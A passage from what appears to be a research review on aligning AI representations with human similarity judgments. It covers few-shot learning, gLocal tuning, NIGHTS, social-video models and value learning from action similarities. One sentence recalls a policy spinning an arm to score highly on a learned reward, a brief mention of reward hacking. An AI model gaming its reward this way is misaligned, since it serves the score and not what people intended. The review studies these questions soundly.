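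The answer therefore depends on which tasks count, which the score doesn't determine. For several tasks, Bobu and colleagues suggest that the target should reflect what matters across all of them. For several people, they suggest combining everyone's features, aligning the robot with each person separately, or building a combined representation and then specializing it. A combined representation grows with every person who cares about something new, and each added feature could be a spurious cue for everyone else.

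When in doubt, it is safer for the encoder to keep a feature, because a tie label can remove an unwanted weight on color, but no label given to the reward model can restore a color that the encoder has discarded. This holds only up to a point, because reward models that learn from raw input, which keeps everything, need a lot of varied data. In one comparison that Bobu and colleagues review, features that people had taught one at a time had a third of the alignment error of raw input, but noisy versions of those features did about as badly as raw input.

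### Similarity to people and learning from few examples

Most evidence on whether human similarity judgments help with later tasks comes from image recognition. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, start with a theory. A teacher describes a new object to a student through triplets, such as "it is closer to the cat than to the bus". Let ε be the share of triplets on which their representations disagree. To the student, each disagreement is like a flipped bit on a noisy line, so placing the object among n known ones in d dimensions takes a number of triplets on the order of

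$$\frac{d \log n}{1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)}$$

At ε = 0.1 the student needs 1.9 times as many triplets as with perfect agreement, and at ε = 0.3 it needs 8.4 times as many. At ε = 0.5 the answers carry no information. Above 0.5 the student needs fewer triplets again, because the answers are usually reversed and a student that accounts for this can flip them back. The theory thus predicts a U-shape, in which medium agreement is worst.

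To test this, the researchers compared 491 vision models with over 425,000 similarity judgments from about 1,200 people. The models most and least like people were better than those in between at *few-shot learning*, which means learning a new classification from a handful of labeled examples. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that most image classifiers get wrong. The five models whose similarities correlated best with people's classified 59.9% of the photographs correctly, compared with 10.3% for the five nearest the average and 30.9% for the five that correlated worst.

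The results fit the theory less closely than they seem to. In the theory, the bottom of the U is at 50% agreement, but the statistical test measured each model's distance from the average model. Models also cluster by family. All the BEiT models were very unlike people and very good at few-shot learning, so the left side of the U may be due more to which families were sampled than to reversed answers. The right side is more convincing, and the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy on its original training task, but similarity to people accounted for only about 20% of the variation in learning from one example per class. The link was weaker on pictures of clothing and weaker still on handwritten digits, which look least like the photographs people had judged. These are correlations between finished models, so they don't establish that making a model more human-like would improve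 it.

### Tuning a model on odd-one-out answers

Ordinary training doesn't reliably give models human-like similarity judgments. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that larger image classifiers were more accurate but not consistently closer to people's judgments. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that stronger data augmentation, a common way to build in invariances, moved models further from human perception at every model size.

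Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, therefore trained on the judgments directly. They used 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, who had each seen three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. The pictures came from a set of 1,854 everyday objects and animals, the THINGS collection mentioned earlier. The researchers left the vision network alone and learned a single matrix W (plus a constant shift) to apply to its output. A "naive" version fitted the human answers and only kept the entries of W small. Their own version, gLocal, minimizes

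$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} + \lambda\,\lVert W - \bar{w} I \rVert^2$$

The global loss is the error on the odd-one-out answers. The local loss penalizes changes to which images are near each other in the original representation. The last term pulls W toward the identity matrix I scaled by w̄, the average of W's diagonal, so that W changes the original representation as little as possible. The table gives results for a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions.

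| Representation | Agreement with people's odd-one-out choices | Accuracy with five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.7% | 67.7% |
| Naive | 60.1% | 47.6% |
| gLocal | 60.1% | 69.9% |

The naive and gLocal versions agree with people equally well, yet they differ by 22 points on the later task. As in the box example, similarity answers can leave out details that matter later. Someone comparing an airplane, an elephant and a football doesn't need the details that distinguish dog breeds, so a matrix fitted only to such answers can discard them. After the naive transformation, only 12% of images kept their nearest neighbor, against 76% with gLocal. For a robot, this suggests adding similarity answers to a representation that already holds a lot of information, with a penalty for losing it. SIRL's encoder had no such protection, and its tests relied on the same features that had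 determined the similarity answers.

gLocal helped most when the new task used broad categories and the test images came from subcategories missing in training. On one such dataset, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. On fine-grained tasks, such as telling textures apart, some models got slightly worse. Networks trained only to classify images improved on the broad categories and almost nowhere else. When the researchers replaced people's choices with wrong ones, performance either stayed the same or got worse, so the benefit seems to come from the human answers.

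Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues later extended this from one matrix to whole networks in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). They first fitted a large "teacher" model to the THINGS answers, including how uncertain people were. They then had the teacher judge new triplets of photographs and trained other vision networks to reproduce its judgments, while keeping the networks' weights close to their original values. This let them generate as much training data as they wanted from a modest set of human answers.

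Before this training, one network represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits because they shared colors, textures or backgrounds. Afterward, it represented lizards as closer to other animals. Removing such cues should help when the surroundings change, and accuracy improved on all the tests in which training and test images came from different subgroups. It also rose by up to 9.5 points on ImageNet-A. With one labeled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers caution that their models don't account for the context of a judgment and that judgments may differ systematically between people and cultures.

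### Which similarity, for which task

Not every kind of similarity helps every task. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?*, fine-tuned several vision models on NIGHTS, a set of 20,000 triplets of generated images. The images in a triplet show roughly the same subject but differ in pose, layout, color or number of objects. The set includes only triplets for which all six to ten raters agreed on which of two images was more like the third.

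The tuned models were better at counting objects in 35 of 36 comparisons, at outlining objects in 16 of 20, and at estimating depth in 27 of 36. They were also better at finding the same item of clothing in another photograph. But they mostly got worse at classifying ordinary photographs. The researchers suggest that on fine-grained tasks, images that look alike to people can belong to different classes.

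They then repeated the tuning with the same number of triplets from other sources. Tuning on the THINGS answers made counting and clothing retrieval worse, and tuning on judgments about small distortions, such as blur, had little effect. Even with NIGHTS, the gain on clothing shrank after about 1,000 training steps. Counting probably improved with NIGHTS because many of its triplets vary the number of objects. Similarity judgments should likewise help a robot only with features that varied among the trips people compared. Requiring raters to agree also limits the method's use in reward learning, where many of the features of interest are ones on which people differ.

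*Beginning with You* (2025) reports benefits from using NIGHTS at the start of training instead of in later fine-tuning. This might suit a robot with an untrained encoder, but the tests were again on images and captions.

### Similarity between social scenes

Videos of people are closer to what a household robot has to judge. Garcia and Isik (2026), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, collected 49,484 odd-one-out answers from 245 people about 250 three-second clips of two people interacting. Participants were told to focus on what the people in the clips were doing, which gave them a purpose but no list of features. Garcia and Isik then trained video models on 200 clips, changing under 2% of each model's parameters. They used the triplet loss plus a second loss that rewards correlation between the model's distances and people's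 over many pairs of clips at once.

They tested the models on the other 50 clips. A version of V-JEPA 2.1, a video model trained to predict missing parts of its input, explained 0.043 of the variation in human similarity judgments before tuning and 0.160 after. The ceiling, set by how consistent people's own answers were, was 0.213. Before tuning, no video model had matched the 0.134 reached by the best language model given only written captions. Training on the caption model's similarities instead of people's reached 0.123, so the human answers contributed information that was missing from the captions.

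Three further tests concern transfer:

- A linear model on the tuned representation was better at predicting how positive, how energetic and how dominated by one person an interaction was, though nobody had labeled these in training. It was slightly worse at predicting whether the people were communicating.
- On animations of two geometric shapes that interact, accuracy rose from 55% to 81%, close to the 83% average agreement among people. The researchers call this zero-shot transfer, but they did train a small classifier on 400 labeled animations.
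- Recognition of ordinary actions rose from 78.2% to 80.3% for V-JEPA 2.1 and stayed the same for another model.

The animations have no faces or bodies, so they are the closest this literature comes to testing a new robot body and a new environment at once. With 100 test animations, the margin of error is about eight points either way, far less than the gain. All the participants came through one American university's research platform, and averaging their answers hides individual differences, so the study provides no evidence about transfer to a new person.

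### From recognizing images to learning rewards

In these experiments, researchers mostly froze an encoder and fitted a small model on top from a few labels, just as SIRL fits a reward to a few preferences. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that similarity answers can make an encoder easier to reuse, and good evidence that careless tuning can ruin one. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when a robot optimizes a learned reward, because none of the image and video studies trained a policy on one. Unlike a classifier tested on existing photographs, a policy searches for whatever scores highest, as happened with the spinning arm in Tien and colleagues' experiments.

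*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) is the most direct test of the link with human values. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent chooses among short written descriptions of ten actions, drawn from a set of 50, and receives a score based on people's moral judgments of the action it picks. Its representation is a fixed table of similarities between actions, taken from a language model, and it learns only the actions' values. The researchers measure how often it picks actions that people consider bad, and then how well it handles actions it has never tried.

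Similarity matters because the agent uses each action's score to predict the scores of similar actions. Suppose stealing candy scores −2 and the agent has tried nothing else. Under Gaussian process regression, one of the methods the researchers analyze, the predicted score for another action is −2 times its similarity to stealing candy (if every action has a similarity of 1 with itself). If the table gives stealing a bicycle a similarity of 0.8, the prediction is −1.6 and the agent will probably avoid it. If the table gives 0.1, the prediction is −0.2, and the agent may have to steal the bicycle to learn its score.

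The experiments supported this reasoning. Agents whose similarity judgments were closer to people's learned faster, took fewer harmful actions and did better on new actions. The pattern held for ten kinds of value judgment, including honesty and fairness. In Wynn and colleagues' analysis, errors in the similarities between old and new actions do more harm than errors in the similarities among old actions.

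That analysis, though, measures how far the agent's predictions drift from those it would have made with the human similarity table, and this drift is an error only if actions that people find similar also deserve similar scores. They may not, as in Goodman's example of three glasses, where water and acid look alike. This problem is less likely with written descriptions of moral choices, because what makes two thefts similar is largely what makes them both wrong. The language models also differed in more than their similarity to people, and a better model may be better both at matching people's similarity judgments and at learning rewards. A cleaner test would tune one model on similarity judgments, leave a copy untuned, and compare the rewards that the two learn from the same feedback.
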